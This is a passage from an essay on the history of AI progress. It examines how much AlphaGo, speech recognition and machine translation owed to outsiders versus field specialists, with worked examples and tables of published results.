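If c is 1 and there have been sixteen visits in all, an untried move that the network rates at 30 per cent has a bonus of 1.2 (0.3 × 4 / 1). An untried move rated at 1 per cent has a bonus of only 0.04, so the program probably won't try it for a long time. If five of the sixteen visits had gone to the 30 per cent move, its bonus would fall to 0.2, and its results would count for more.

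When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of one quick roll-out. If the network predicts 0.4 and the roll-out ends in a win, worth 1, the position gets a value of 0.7.

The team also tested AlphaGo with parts removed. On a single machine, the complete program had an Elo rating of 2890. Its rating fell to 2416 without the value network and to 1457 without either network. The commercial version of Crazy Stone was rated 1929. DeepMind's tree search alone was therefore much weaker than the specialists' best program, and AlphaGo needed its neural networks to surpass it.

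Human games mattered too. The network that imitated people worked better inside the search than a stronger copy trained further through self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. The network's inputs also included handmade Go features, such as whether a ladder (a common capturing chase) would succeed, but these mattered less. With only the raw board and the recent moves, the network still predicted 55.7 per cent of human moves.

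### Who was on the team

DeepMind was new to computer Go and best known for a program that learned to play Atari video games. But many of the people it put on AlphaGo were computer-Go insiders.

Silver finished a doctorate on reinforcement learning and Go in 2010, after his work on MoGo. He also wrote a paper on learning in computer Go with Martin Müller and Richard Sutton, who wrote the essay "The Bitter Lesson". Aja Huang was a 6-dan amateur player who finished a doctorate in 2011 on Monte Carlo tree search in Go. According to his Chessprogramming wiki page, *Shih-Chieh Huang*, he wrote the program Erica with support from his supervisor, Coulom, and it won gold at the 2010 Computer Olympiad. He then worked with Müller on the Go program Fuego at the University of Alberta.

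In an interview quoted by ChessBase, Silver said that AlphaGo began as a pilot project with Huang and Chris Maddison, an intern from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Their network reached amateur dan level without looking ahead. Silver told Demis Hassabis that somebody was going to use deep learning to reach the top level of Go, and Hassabis answered, "let's make sure it's us."

The team grew to twenty authors. Even some of the machine-learning specialists had a history with Go. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to create the ImageNet winner AlexNet, had published on imitating Go experts with convolutional networks in 2008, and Thore Graepel had published on predicting Go moves in 2006. In the paper's list of contributions, different groups are credited with the search, the neural networks and the evaluation framework, and only Silver and Huang appear in all three.

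A team of computer-Go specialists and other AI researchers built AlphaGo at a general AI laboratory. Silver and Hassabis (2016) stressed in *AlphaGo* that the program used general learning techniques and was not an expert system with handmade rules. This is largely true, but the people who chose those techniques had spent years learning what worked in Go.

### How much came from hardware

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

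In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), written just before the Lee Sedol match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked how much of AlphaGo's strength was due to its algorithm. He pointed out that its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster. He could find no other current Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. Brundage wrote that with 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.

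Readers can check this against the ratings that Silver and colleagues published. The AlphaGo versions below had two seconds per move, while the older programs had five.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

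The one-GPU version of AlphaGo, which Brundage describes as "slightly" ahead of Crazy Stone, led it by 252 points, or about one amateur rank. But a second GPU added 557 points, twice what AlphaGo gained when it went from 8 GPUs to 280, and should have been enough for it to score about 99 per cent against Crazy Stone. The one-GPU version's neural networks could not keep up with its search, so it is a poor guide to what the method could do on modest equipment. The older method had not matched professionals even on large machines. MoGo's developers had run it on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer, yet all its wins against professionals on the full board in 2008 and 2009 came with at least six handicap stones.

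Brundage's case is stronger on the choice of opponent. By early 2016, Crazy Stone and the standard version of Zen were no longer the best comparison, because rivals had begun to add neural networks. Facebook's darkforest, by Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu, had climbed two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5 dan on KGS. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly thanks to neural networks, and Brundage thought it might have matched the one-GPU AlphaGo. The specialists were already moving to the same general method, though even with 64 GPUs, darkforest's largest version still ranked below Crazy Stone's 6 dan.

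Training was a bigger obstacle for a small team. DeepMind trained the three networks on 50 GPUs for a total of four weeks and a day. Lee and colleagues calculated that a group with four GPUs would need about a year for the same training, plus 2,411 days to generate the self-play games. The second figure looks a hundred times too high, because they assumed 100 games for each of the 30 million positions, while the AlphaGo paper describes one game for each, which would take about 24 days. Even so, a single attempt would take more than a year, and a team would need more than one to get every setting right.

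AlphaGo was a decisive jump, but only moderately ahead of the earlier trend. The best programs had risen eleven ranks in nine years, from 6 kyu to 6 dan. Silver and colleagues equate one rank with about 230 Elo points, so the single-machine version's 961-point lead over Crazy Stone was about four ranks. That is three to four years of progress at the average rate since 2006, or more at the slower rate just before AlphaGo. Brundage likewise thought the win over Fan Hui came perhaps a few years early.

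### AlphaGo Zero and built-in knowledge

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, with no human games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, that May. That score corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. The result settled whether AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games, which Brundage had left open in 2016.

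DeepMind titled its AlphaGo Zero paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* and described the program as starting from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in Monte Carlo tree search rather than having the program learn it. They also supplied the convolutional layers, the rules, and a procedure that uses the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. DeepMind's Atari program had no tree search or rules built in. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried that program on Go and failed, though he offered no evidence of this.

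Marcus is right that the program was not a blank slate, but tree search and convolution are both general methods. Convolution had already succeeded in image recognition, and researchers have used Monte Carlo tree search for scheduling, planning and other games. Only the rules and the symmetry procedure were specific to Go, and neither contained information about how to play well. When DeepMind moved to chess with AlphaZero, it dropped the symmetry procedure and kept the tree search and the neural network.

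His objection is stronger when applied to the people involved. Computer-Go researchers had learned over years of work that tree search suited Go, and DeepMind had hired some of them. Ten of AlphaGo Zero's seventeen authors, including Silver and Huang, had worked on the original AlphaGo. Another author was Fan Hui, who had joined DeepMind's effort after losing to AlphaGo in 2015.

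## Speech recognition: information theorists, then neural networks

In the 1970s, the system that met the targets of a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA (then called ARPA) borrowed its structure from a competing statistical system but dropped some of that system's probabilities. Sutton's account, in which statistical models won the competition, is therefore only partly right. Statistical methods took over the field in the 1980s, largely through an IBM group whose leader had never worked on speech before. Deep neural networks followed around 2010, and then systems trained end to end on very large collections of recordings.

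### The ARPA programme

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, complained in a published letter that people in speech recognition behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that they built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, thinks the letter did enormous damage. For a decade or so, most American researchers either avoided speech recognition or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary.

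ARPA was an exception. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell set a five-year target of building a system that understood connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10 per cent of sentences misunderstood. The group recommended using many more sources of knowledge, from acoustics to grammar and meaning.

Raj Reddy led work on several designs at Carnegie Mellon University, which he compares in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, and each posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard" for the others to check. When the system was recognising spoken chess moves, the meaning module could reject a move that made no sense on the board. Hearsay-I got 7 per cent of the words wrong in chess but 45 per cent across a wider range of tasks.

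James Baker, a doctoral student in the same department, replaced the modules with a single mathematical model. His system, Dragon, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as sounds produced by a sequence of unobserved states. A state might be the first part of the "s" in "six". Each state makes some sounds more likely than others, and at each step the model has a fixed probability of staying in its current state or moving to another. If steps are a hundredth of a second long and the chance of staying is 0.8, the state lasts 5 steps on average, or a twentieth of a second.

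The recogniser has to find the most probable sequence of states behind a recording. It doesn't have to list every sequence, because it needs to keep only the best path into each state. Suppose two paths reach the same state. The first has a score of 0.02 and a transition probability of 0.5, which gives 0.010, and the second has 0.03 and 0.2, which gives 0.006. Any continuation will multiply both results by the same numbers, so the program can drop the second path.

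Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, put grammar, pronunciation and acoustics into one network of such states. Dragon identified 83 per cent of 578 test words, much better than Hearsay-I. But it needed about three minutes of computing for each second of speech on the largest of Baker's five tasks, by his formula.

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre built with Reddy, kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. Its "beam search" followed only the paths that scored nearly as well as the best one, whereas Dragon followed every path. In September 1976 Harpy met ARPA's target with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences. Hearsay-II, a more flexible version of the blackboard design, was 2 to 20 times slower.

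In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek nevertheless calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the ARPA recognisers. That is hard to defend on measured results, since Harpy was faster and more accurate. Jelinek also had a stake in Dragon's approach, because he had hired Baker and was using the same kind of model at IBM. But he was right about which approach had a future. Harpy's designers had to compile a restricted grammar into the network in advance, and Reddy acknowledged that this would be difficult to extend to very large vocabularies.

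Judged by employer, everyone on these teams was an insider. But Baker was new to speech, and in his thesis he thanks his wife, Janet Baker, for introducing him to the problem. The mathematics came from Leonard Baum and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US government research centre where Baker had once had a summer job.

### IBM's information theorists

IBM began its speech recognition project because it worried that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed. Jelinek recalls that somebody suggested speech recognition would need much more, and a task force recommended setting up a group. Jelinek came for the summer of 1972 and was soon running the group.

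Jelinek had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and had taught it at Cornell for ten years. As a student he had wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser wouldn't allow it. Lalit Bahl, another leading member, had also written his doctoral thesis on information theory, and Robert Mercer was, in Jelinek's words, a "freshly graduated physicist". Three members came from a small IBM speech laboratory in Raleigh, North Carolina. By Jelinek's count, only those three and Raimo Bakis knew anything about speech when the group started.

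The group treated recognition as a problem of decoding. A speaker has a string of words W in mind, the voice and microphone turn it into a sound A, and the recogniser has to work back to the words. It wants the W that is most probable given A. By Bayes' rule,

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

The probability of the sound, P(A), is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose

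best W = the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W)

This is the noisy-channel formula. IBM named P(A|W) the acoustic model and P(W) the language model. The acoustic model gives the probability that the words W would produce the sound A, and the language model gives the probability that someone would say W at all.

Suppose someone says "pay the fine" to a speech recogniser but blurs the "f" a little, so the sound fits "pay the vine" slightly better.

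| Candidate | P(A\|W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay the fine | 0.002 | 0.00006 | 0.00000012 |
| pay the vine | 0.003 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000000003 |

The first candidate wins by a factor of 400, although it matches the sound less well. The program needs only an estimate of how often people use each phrase, not a rule about fines or vines.

To get that estimate, the group counted trigrams, or runs of three words, in a body of text. The chance of "fine" after "pay the" is the number of times "pay the fine" occurs, divided by the number of times "pay the" occurs. But many perfectly good trigrams never occur in a given text. If "pay the levy" is missing, its probability comes out as zero, and the recogniser can never get it right. So the group blended three frequencies:

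P(levy | pay the) = λ₃ f(levy | pay the) + λ₂ f(levy | the) + λ₁ f(levy)

With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted average of the frequencies 0, 0.001 and 0.0001 is 0.00031. That is small, but a clear enough sound can now outweigh it.

In about 1978 the group moved from artificial sentences to IBM's office correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It promised that the resulting system, Tangora, would run in roughly real time by 1984, and Jelinek says the group kept that promise. Tangora had to be trained separately for each speaker, and speakers had to pause between words.

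The acoustic side used hidden Markov models, as Dragon had. IBM's group and Baker arrived at these models separately, and the Bakers later joined IBM. Some speech insiders had also been moving toward statistical methods. Only two of the systems Baker surveyed in 1975 had explicit statistical models, the one from Jelinek's group and ARCS, which the Raleigh specialists built.

Even so, this is a better case for outsiders than chess or Go. The method was general and came from another field, and most of the people who made it work had no background in speech when they started, though by 1984 they had twelve years of experience. IBM, their employer, had already worked on speech, and had shown a machine that recognised spoken digits at the 1964 World's Fair. It also had plenty of computers and was willing to wait for results, at a time when Pierce's letter had reduced the competition.

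Other researchers were slow to follow. Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammars who heard Jelinek speak in 1984, recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he was sure the approach "could not possibly be useful". Liberman credits automatic scoring with changing minds. IBM compared methods by automatically measuring their errors on fixed test data, and in 1986 DARPA began requiring all its speech contractors to do the same. Progress then came from a very large number of small improvements. The jump was decisive, because the old approach was displaced, but it took more than a decade and can't be dated to a single year.

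The established laboratories made many of those improvements. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014), Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx-I (1987) was the first system to show that a recogniser could work without training on each speaker. Its successor had the best accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. Both systems used hidden Markov models.

### The linguists Jelinek is supposed to have fired

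People who tell this story as a victory for outsiders usually repeat Jelinek's remark that his speech recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist. He evidently did say something of the kind, but Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* warns that the wording and date are uncertain. According to a standard textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, Jelinek remembered it as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up", which doesn't mention firing. Another version, in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of an old Wikipedia article, has "phonetician/linguist" and dates the remark to a 1985 workshop. Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, finds that Jelinek seemed to trace it to his own 1988 paper, and that he acknowledged the remark with some qualifications in a 2004 talk.

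IBM's management had lent the speech group three linguists, who later went back to their own department. One of them, Stan Petrick, had told his colleagues not to worry about modelling English because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never produced one. The group still wanted a grammar, and in 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammatical structure of a large number of English sentences so that a program could learn grammar from them statistically. Jelinek preferred ordinary native speakers to linguists for this work because he wanted quantity and expected their mistakes to cancel out, though linguists at Lancaster had designed the annotation scheme.

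### Toronto and Microsoft

For the next twenty years the standard recogniser was a hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixtures. Each state had its own set of overlapping bell curves, which described the sounds it was likely to produce. Speech researchers had tried neural networks in place of the mixtures, and Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan had a working system that combined neural networks with hidden Markov models by about 1990, but Gaussian mixtures remained standard.

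In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, doctoral students of the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, used a network with many layers to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, in TIMIT, a small set of recordings of sentences read aloud. Their error rate was 23.0 per cent, lower than the established methods had achieved. Dahl came from machine learning, but Mohamed had worked in speech groups in Egypt and Belgium before he moved to Toronto.

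Li Deng of Microsoft, who had been studying speech since the 1980s, invited Hinton to the company's laboratory near Seattle that year. Mohamed and Dahl followed as interns. Dahl worked with Deng and Dong Yu, also of Microsoft, to extend the method from recognizing individual speech sounds to recognizing real voice searches with a large vocabulary.

The network replaced little besides the Gaussian mixtures. It takes a short stretch of sound and gives a probability for each of several thousand states. The noisy-channel formula uses the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so the program divides each state's probability by how common that state is in speech overall. If the network gives 0.6 to a state that makes up 3 per cent of speech and 0.3 to one that makes up 1 per cent, the scores are 20 and 30, so the rarer state fits the sound better.

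The states, the pronunciation dictionary, the language model and the search all stayed. Huang and colleagues count this as the main advantage of the design, because decades of earlier speech research remained usable. The states came from earlier work at IBM, which had introduced models of each sound in the context of its neighbours and grouped the 125,000 possible combinations into a manageable number. The old recogniser also prepared the training data by marking which state each slice of a recording belonged to.

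In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu, all at Microsoft, published the result that convinced much of the field. Using 309 hours of training speech from Switchboard, a public collection of recorded telephone conversations, they cut the share of words their recogniser got wrong by about a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent.

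A year later, researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM pooled their findings in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). The comparisons below use the same training data for both methods.

| Task | Training speech (hours) | Error with Gaussian mixtures (%) | Error with deep network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
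| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |

Neural networks cut errors by a third on the Switchboard test, their best-known result, but by only 16, 9 and 7 per cent on the other tests. However, a conventional system needed 2,000 hours of speech to reach an error rate of 18.6 per cent on Switchboard, more than six times as much as the network needed. Even so, the Switchboard gain may not have been a large discontinuity. If specialists had been reducing errors by 5 per cent a year, a cut of a third equalled less than eight years of progress, and at 10 per cent a year it equalled less than four.

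The jump was still decisive, and a mixed team at established companies made it. The general method came from a university group that mostly worked on other things, and a speech veteran sought it out. Money explains little of the jump, since Microsoft's comparison held the training data fixed and other laboratories could get the Switchboard recordings. AlexNet, the image-recognition network from Hinton's group, came in 2012, after the speech results.

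### End-to-end training

Baidu, the Chinese search company, removed most of the traditional speech-recognition components that Toronto and Microsoft had kept. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) came from its new laboratory in Silicon Valley, where Andrew Ng and Adam Coates had gathered people from machine learning and high-performance computing. Few had long careers in speech, though Awni Hannun had worked on it with Ng at Stanford.

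Deep Speech uses one neural network to turn sound directly into letters, without phones, a pronunciation dictionary or a hidden Markov model. For each slice of sound, the network predicts a letter, a space or a blank. The program then merges repeats and deletes the blanks, so "cc–aa–t" becomes "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

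The network spelled by ear and wrote "bostin" for "Boston". Baidu corrected this with a language model that counted runs of words, much as IBM's had, and chose the text with the highest value of

log P(letters | sound) + α log P(text) + β × (number of words)

Here α and β are weights that the team tuned. The first two terms do much the same work as Jelinek's two models.

Most of Deep Speech's improvement came from more training data. When Baidu trained the network on Switchboard's 300 hours alone, the network's error rate on a standard set of telephone calls was 25.9 per cent. A good Gaussian-mixture system had an error rate of 25.8 per cent, and a hybrid of the Toronto–Microsoft kind had 18.4. Adding 2,000 hours from another public collection lowered Deep Speech's error rate to 16.0 per cent, the best published figure for the full set. On the easier half of the calls, an IBM hybrid still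 did better, with an error rate of 10.4 per cent against Deep Speech's 12.6.

Baidu also recorded 5,000 hours of people reading aloud and mixed background noise into its training data. On Baidu's own noisy test recordings, Deep Speech got 19.1 per cent of words wrong, compared with 30.5 per cent for Google's service, the best of four commercial rivals. A company's own test deserves some suspicion, but the gap is wide. Near-outsiders built Deep Speech with a general method, which needed far more speech than the specialists' design to do better.

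OpenAI trained Whisper on much more data, as *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes. OpenAI was new to speech recognition and best known for its language models, and Whisper uses the same type of network, the transformer. The team collected 680,000 hours of already transcribed audio from the internet, in nearly a hundred languages. It tried to filter out transcripts produced by other speech recognisers, because a model trained on those would learn their mistakes. People had produced the rest, so Whisper, like the language models Rogers discusses, depended on a vast amount of human work done for other purposes.

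On LibriSpeech, a standard test of audiobook recordings, Whisper's best error rate was about 2.5 per cent. Specialists had reached that level in 2019 and had since cut it to 1.4 per cent. But Whisper had never trained on LibriSpeech recordings. The team compared it with a model that had trained on them and scored about the same on the test. Across other English tests, that model got an average of 29.3 per cent of words wrong, while Whisper got 12.8 per cent wrong. A forecaster who watched only LibriSpeech would have missed this jump in reliability on unfamiliar recordings, which matters more to users than the audiobook record.

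The specialists responded much as Stockfish's developers did in chess. In late 2025 the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, placed Nvidia's Canary-Qwen near the top for English, with an average error rate of 5.6 per cent, against 7.4 for a later version of Whisper. IBM was also among the leaders. New entries displace old ones every few months, so the order may well have changed in 2026. Canary-Qwen joins a network built for speech to a general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is still a specialised model, trained to transcribe, but its estimates of which words are likely to follow one another come from the general model.

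## Machine translation: from IBM's statisticians to general language models

In 1987 members of IBM's speech group began trying to translate French into English by computer, although none of them spoke French. Their statistical method eventually took over a field that linguists had led. Neural networks displaced it after 2014, and general-purpose language models now beat the leading commercial translation engines. Newcomers did much to start each of these changes, but specialists soon did much of the work.

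### Linguists' rules and parliamentary records

Warren Weaver suggested using statistics for machine translation in the 1949 memorandum that launched the field, and Hutchins (1995) writes that researchers in the early 1950s relied on dictionaries and statistics partly because linguists had little to offer them. But computers of that time were far too weak for the statistical approach. American government and industry instead funded projects such as the one at Georgetown University, where linguists looked for ways to code their knowledge of language. Pigott (1993) traces Systran, later the best-known commercial system, to that work. To translate French into English, for example, a rule-based system of this kind analyses each sentence with a handwritten grammar, looks up the words in a dictionary, and applies more rules to produce the English.

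IBM's group started from data. John Cocke, an IBM computer scientist, heard from a fellow passenger on a plane that the Canadian parliament kept its proceedings, known as Hansard, in computer-readable English and French. Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, recall trying out translation while Jelinek, their manager, was on holiday, and assuring him by telephone that everything was on schedule. Jelinek instead remembered that he and Robert Mercer picked translation during their walks after lunch, with stock-market modelling as the other candidate. Asked in 2013 why the group had chosen translation, Mercer said it was probably because of the Hansard data.

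The IBM group reused the noisy-channel formula from speech recognition, with a French sentence in place of the recorded sound. It already had a language model for English and added a translation model, which gives the probability that an English sentence would be translated as a particular French one. Peter Brown said the group had nothing against linguistics but "just didn't know any".

### How a program learns which words match

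Hansard showed which sentences matched, but not which words. IBM solved this with a series of five models, which Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994) describe in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*. The simplest, Model 1, has a number t(f|e) for every pair of words, the probability that the English word e translates as the French word f. Take a training set of just two sentence pairs:

- the dog / le chien
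- the cat / le chat

There are three French words, so every probability starts at 1/3. Each round of training then has two steps.

1. Share out the counts. Each French word has one count to divide among the English words in its own pair, in proportion to their current probabilities. These are all equal in the first round. In the first pair, "le" therefore gives half a count to "the" and half to "dog", and so does "chien". In the second pair, "le" and "chat" each give half a count to "the" and half to "cat".
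2. Recalculate the probabilities. "The" has collected 1 count from "le" (half from each pair), 0.5 from "chien" and 0.5 from "chat", which makes 2 in all. Dividing by 2 gives t(le|the) = 0.5 and 0.25 for each of the others. "Dog" has 0.5 from "le" and 0.5 from "chien", so both of its probabilities are 0.5.

In the second round, "dog" gets two-thirds of the count for "chien", up from half, because the probability of "chien" is 0.5 given "dog" but only 0.25 given "the".

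| Probability | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t(le\|the) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| t(chien\|the) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| t(le\|dog) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| t(chien\|dog) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

More rounds bring t(le|the) and t(chien|dog) close to 1, because "le" occurs in every pair that has "the", while "chien" occurs only with "dog". Nobody has to supply a dictionary. This procedure is the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which the group already knew from its speech work.

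The later models add word order and the number of French words that each English word produces ("not" usually gives both "ne" and "pas"). Training for each model starts from the previous model's results, because only Model 1 is sure to reach the best possible values. Training on 2.2 million sentence pairs took IBM ten days on fifteen workstations, or 3,600 processor-hours. The method was general, but its information about French came from the Canadian parliament's translators.

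### The review and the ARPA tests

The group sent its first results to COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in 1988. An anonymous reviewer wrote that Weaver had proposed the statistical approach in 1949 and that it was "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950", adding, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek printed part of this in 2009 as a "rejection review", but Brown and Mercer say that the conference accepted the paper anyway, and *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) does appear in that year's proceedings. The review is good evidence of one specialist's contempt, but the specialists' conference still accepted the outsiders' paper.

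Money was a more serious problem. IBM was doing badly, and its head of computer science called translation a luxury. A three-year contract from ARPA kept the project going. The group named its system Candide, after the first novel that Brown and Mercer read on a two-week French course.

ARPA tested Candide against Systran and other commercial systems. English speakers marked each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency (how well it read) and adequacy (how much of an expert translation's content it contained). *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) gives the results up to 1993, and *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) gives those for January 1994. The two papers use different formulas to convert marks to scores, so the table below shows the scores converted back to average marks.

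| Test | Fluency: Candide | Fluency: commercial system | Adequacy: Candide | Adequacy: commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2.56 | 2.33 (Systran) | 2.88 | 3.43 (Systran) |
| 1993 | 2.90 | 2.70 (Systran) | 3.35 | 3.72 (Systran) |
| January 1994 | 3.10 | 3.22 (XLT) | 3.55 | 4.14 (XLT) |

Candide's translations were in better English than Systran's but lost more of the meaning. In 1993, readers of Systran's translations answered 81 per cent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 73 per cent for readers of Candide's. XLT, the best French system in 1994, scored higher than Candide on every measure. The test texts were news stories and reports of company mergers, while IBM had trained its models on parliamentary debates, which put Candide at a disadvantage. Even so, after five years of work the outsiders had roughly matched the rule-based systems, though they had not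 yet made a decisive jump.

Yorick Wilks, who had worked on translation by symbolic methods since the 1970s, argued that even this result owed a lot to linguistics. In *Stone Soup and the French Room*, Wilks (1994) says that IBM's purely statistical system could translate at most about 40 per cent of sentences acceptably. He credits linguistic knowledge with the rest, and compares the statistical method to the stone in a folk tale where a traveller makes soup from a stone and the villagers' vegetables provide all the flavour. Candide did use linguistic knowledge by then. It replaced French verb forms with an infinitive and a tense marker, and it rearranged "my aunt's pen" to look more like "le stylo de ma tante" before translating. Mercer had built a computer-readable table of 12,000 French verbs.

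In IBM's test on 100 short Hansard sentences, Candide translated 45 correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993. Nobody published how much of that gain came from linguistics, so Wilks's explanation is plausible but unproven. Brown and Mercer never disputed that linguistics was useful, and Brown was studying grammar before they left for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies in 1993.

### The outsiders' method becomes the specialists' method

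Other people turned the IBM models into the standard approach. By the mid-2000s most research systems were phrase-based, meaning that they translated short runs of words together. A phrase-based system starts from word alignments like those of the IBM models and uses them to collect matching runs from its training text. If "pomme de terre" lines up with "potato" 90 times out of 100, the pair gets a probability of 0.9, and the program no longer risks writing "apple of earth". To translate a sentence, it combines such pairs and picks the combination with the highest value of

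λ₁ log P(phrases) + λ₂ log P(English) + λ₃ log P(word order)

The weights λ let developers trust one model more than another. Brown said in 2013 that he and Mercer wondered how they could have been so stupid as to miss this idea.

The people who built these systems were translation specialists. Franz Och, who led Google's work, had written his doctorate on statistical translation, and Philipp Koehn wrote the textbook on it. The field's yearly contest, WMT, was still called the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation in 2014. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), by Kenneth Church, an early advocate of statistics, cites a study of 16,500 computational linguistics papers that placed the shift to statistics in 1988. Church thought the shift had gone too far and left little room for other approaches.

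Data and computing had become a large part of the specialists' advantage too. In *Beyond bitext*, Lopez and Post (2013) reported that human judges at WMT from 2010 to 2013 ranked an anonymous online service first in 18 of 34 language tasks and second in 12. Philip Resnik, a linguist who had been an intern with IBM's group, told the same 2013 workshop that it was depressing to spend a year on an interesting idea and then get a bigger improvement by doubling the language model's training data.

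### Neural translation

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google, who all came from machine learning, published a translation system that was a single neural network in two halves. An encoder read the source sentence one word at a time and turned it into a fixed-length list of numbers. A decoder wrote the translation from that list, also one word at a time. The system had no phrase table or separate alignment model.

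"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (2014) compared neural translation with a phrase-based system on English-to-French news, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many runs of words a translation shares with a human one. Five neural networks working together scored 34.8, against 33.3 for the phrase-based system. When the networks instead chose among the phrase-based system's thousand best candidate translations, the score rose to 36.5. The best system from that year's WMT translation contest scored 37.0, so the networks did remarkably well for a first attempt but did not surpass the leading system.

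Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working in Montreal, thought the fixed list of numbers was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their network kept a separate list for each source word and selected which lists to use for each word of the translation. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 36.2, ahead of the phrase-based system's 35.6. Over all sentences, it scored 28.5 against 33.3, because its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language.

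The Montreal researchers were newcomers with close links to specialists. Cho, Bahdanau and Bengio had written a paper earlier that year with Holger Schwenk, a translation researcher at Le Mans who had spent years adding neural networks to statistical systems. Schwenk also supplied the phrase-based baseline and candidate translations that Google's team used.

Specialists also solved the problem of unknown words. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch, from the statistical translation group at Edinburgh, split rare words into common pieces, so that a network could produce names and long German compounds that were missing from its training data. Edinburgh's neural system then won the English-to-German task at WMT in 2016. Large language models still split text in much the same way.

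Google introduced neural translation in its public service later in 2016. Its general research group, Google Brain, built the system with the Google Translate team, which included Wolfgang and Klaus Macherey, who had long specialised in statistical translation. Google announced that the new system made 60 per cent fewer errors than its phrase-based one. That figure comes from bilingual raters, who scored translations of single sentences from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The neural system had therefore closed 60 per cent of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators (0.57 out of 0.95), which is impressive, but the raters did not count errors.

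This jump was decisive. Two years after the first competitive results, the largest translation service and a leading university group had both switched, and phrase-based systems soon disappeared from the top of the WMT rankings. The new architecture came mainly from outsiders, but the team that deployed it included both insiders and outsiders, and their company had been a leader in translation for a decade.

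### Attention and the transformer

The Montreal network chooses among source words using a method called attention. The Montreal researchers presented the network as learning "to align and translate" together, and its attention weights do much the same job as IBM's word alignments. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, built a network that relied on attention alone to connect words, and called it the transformer.

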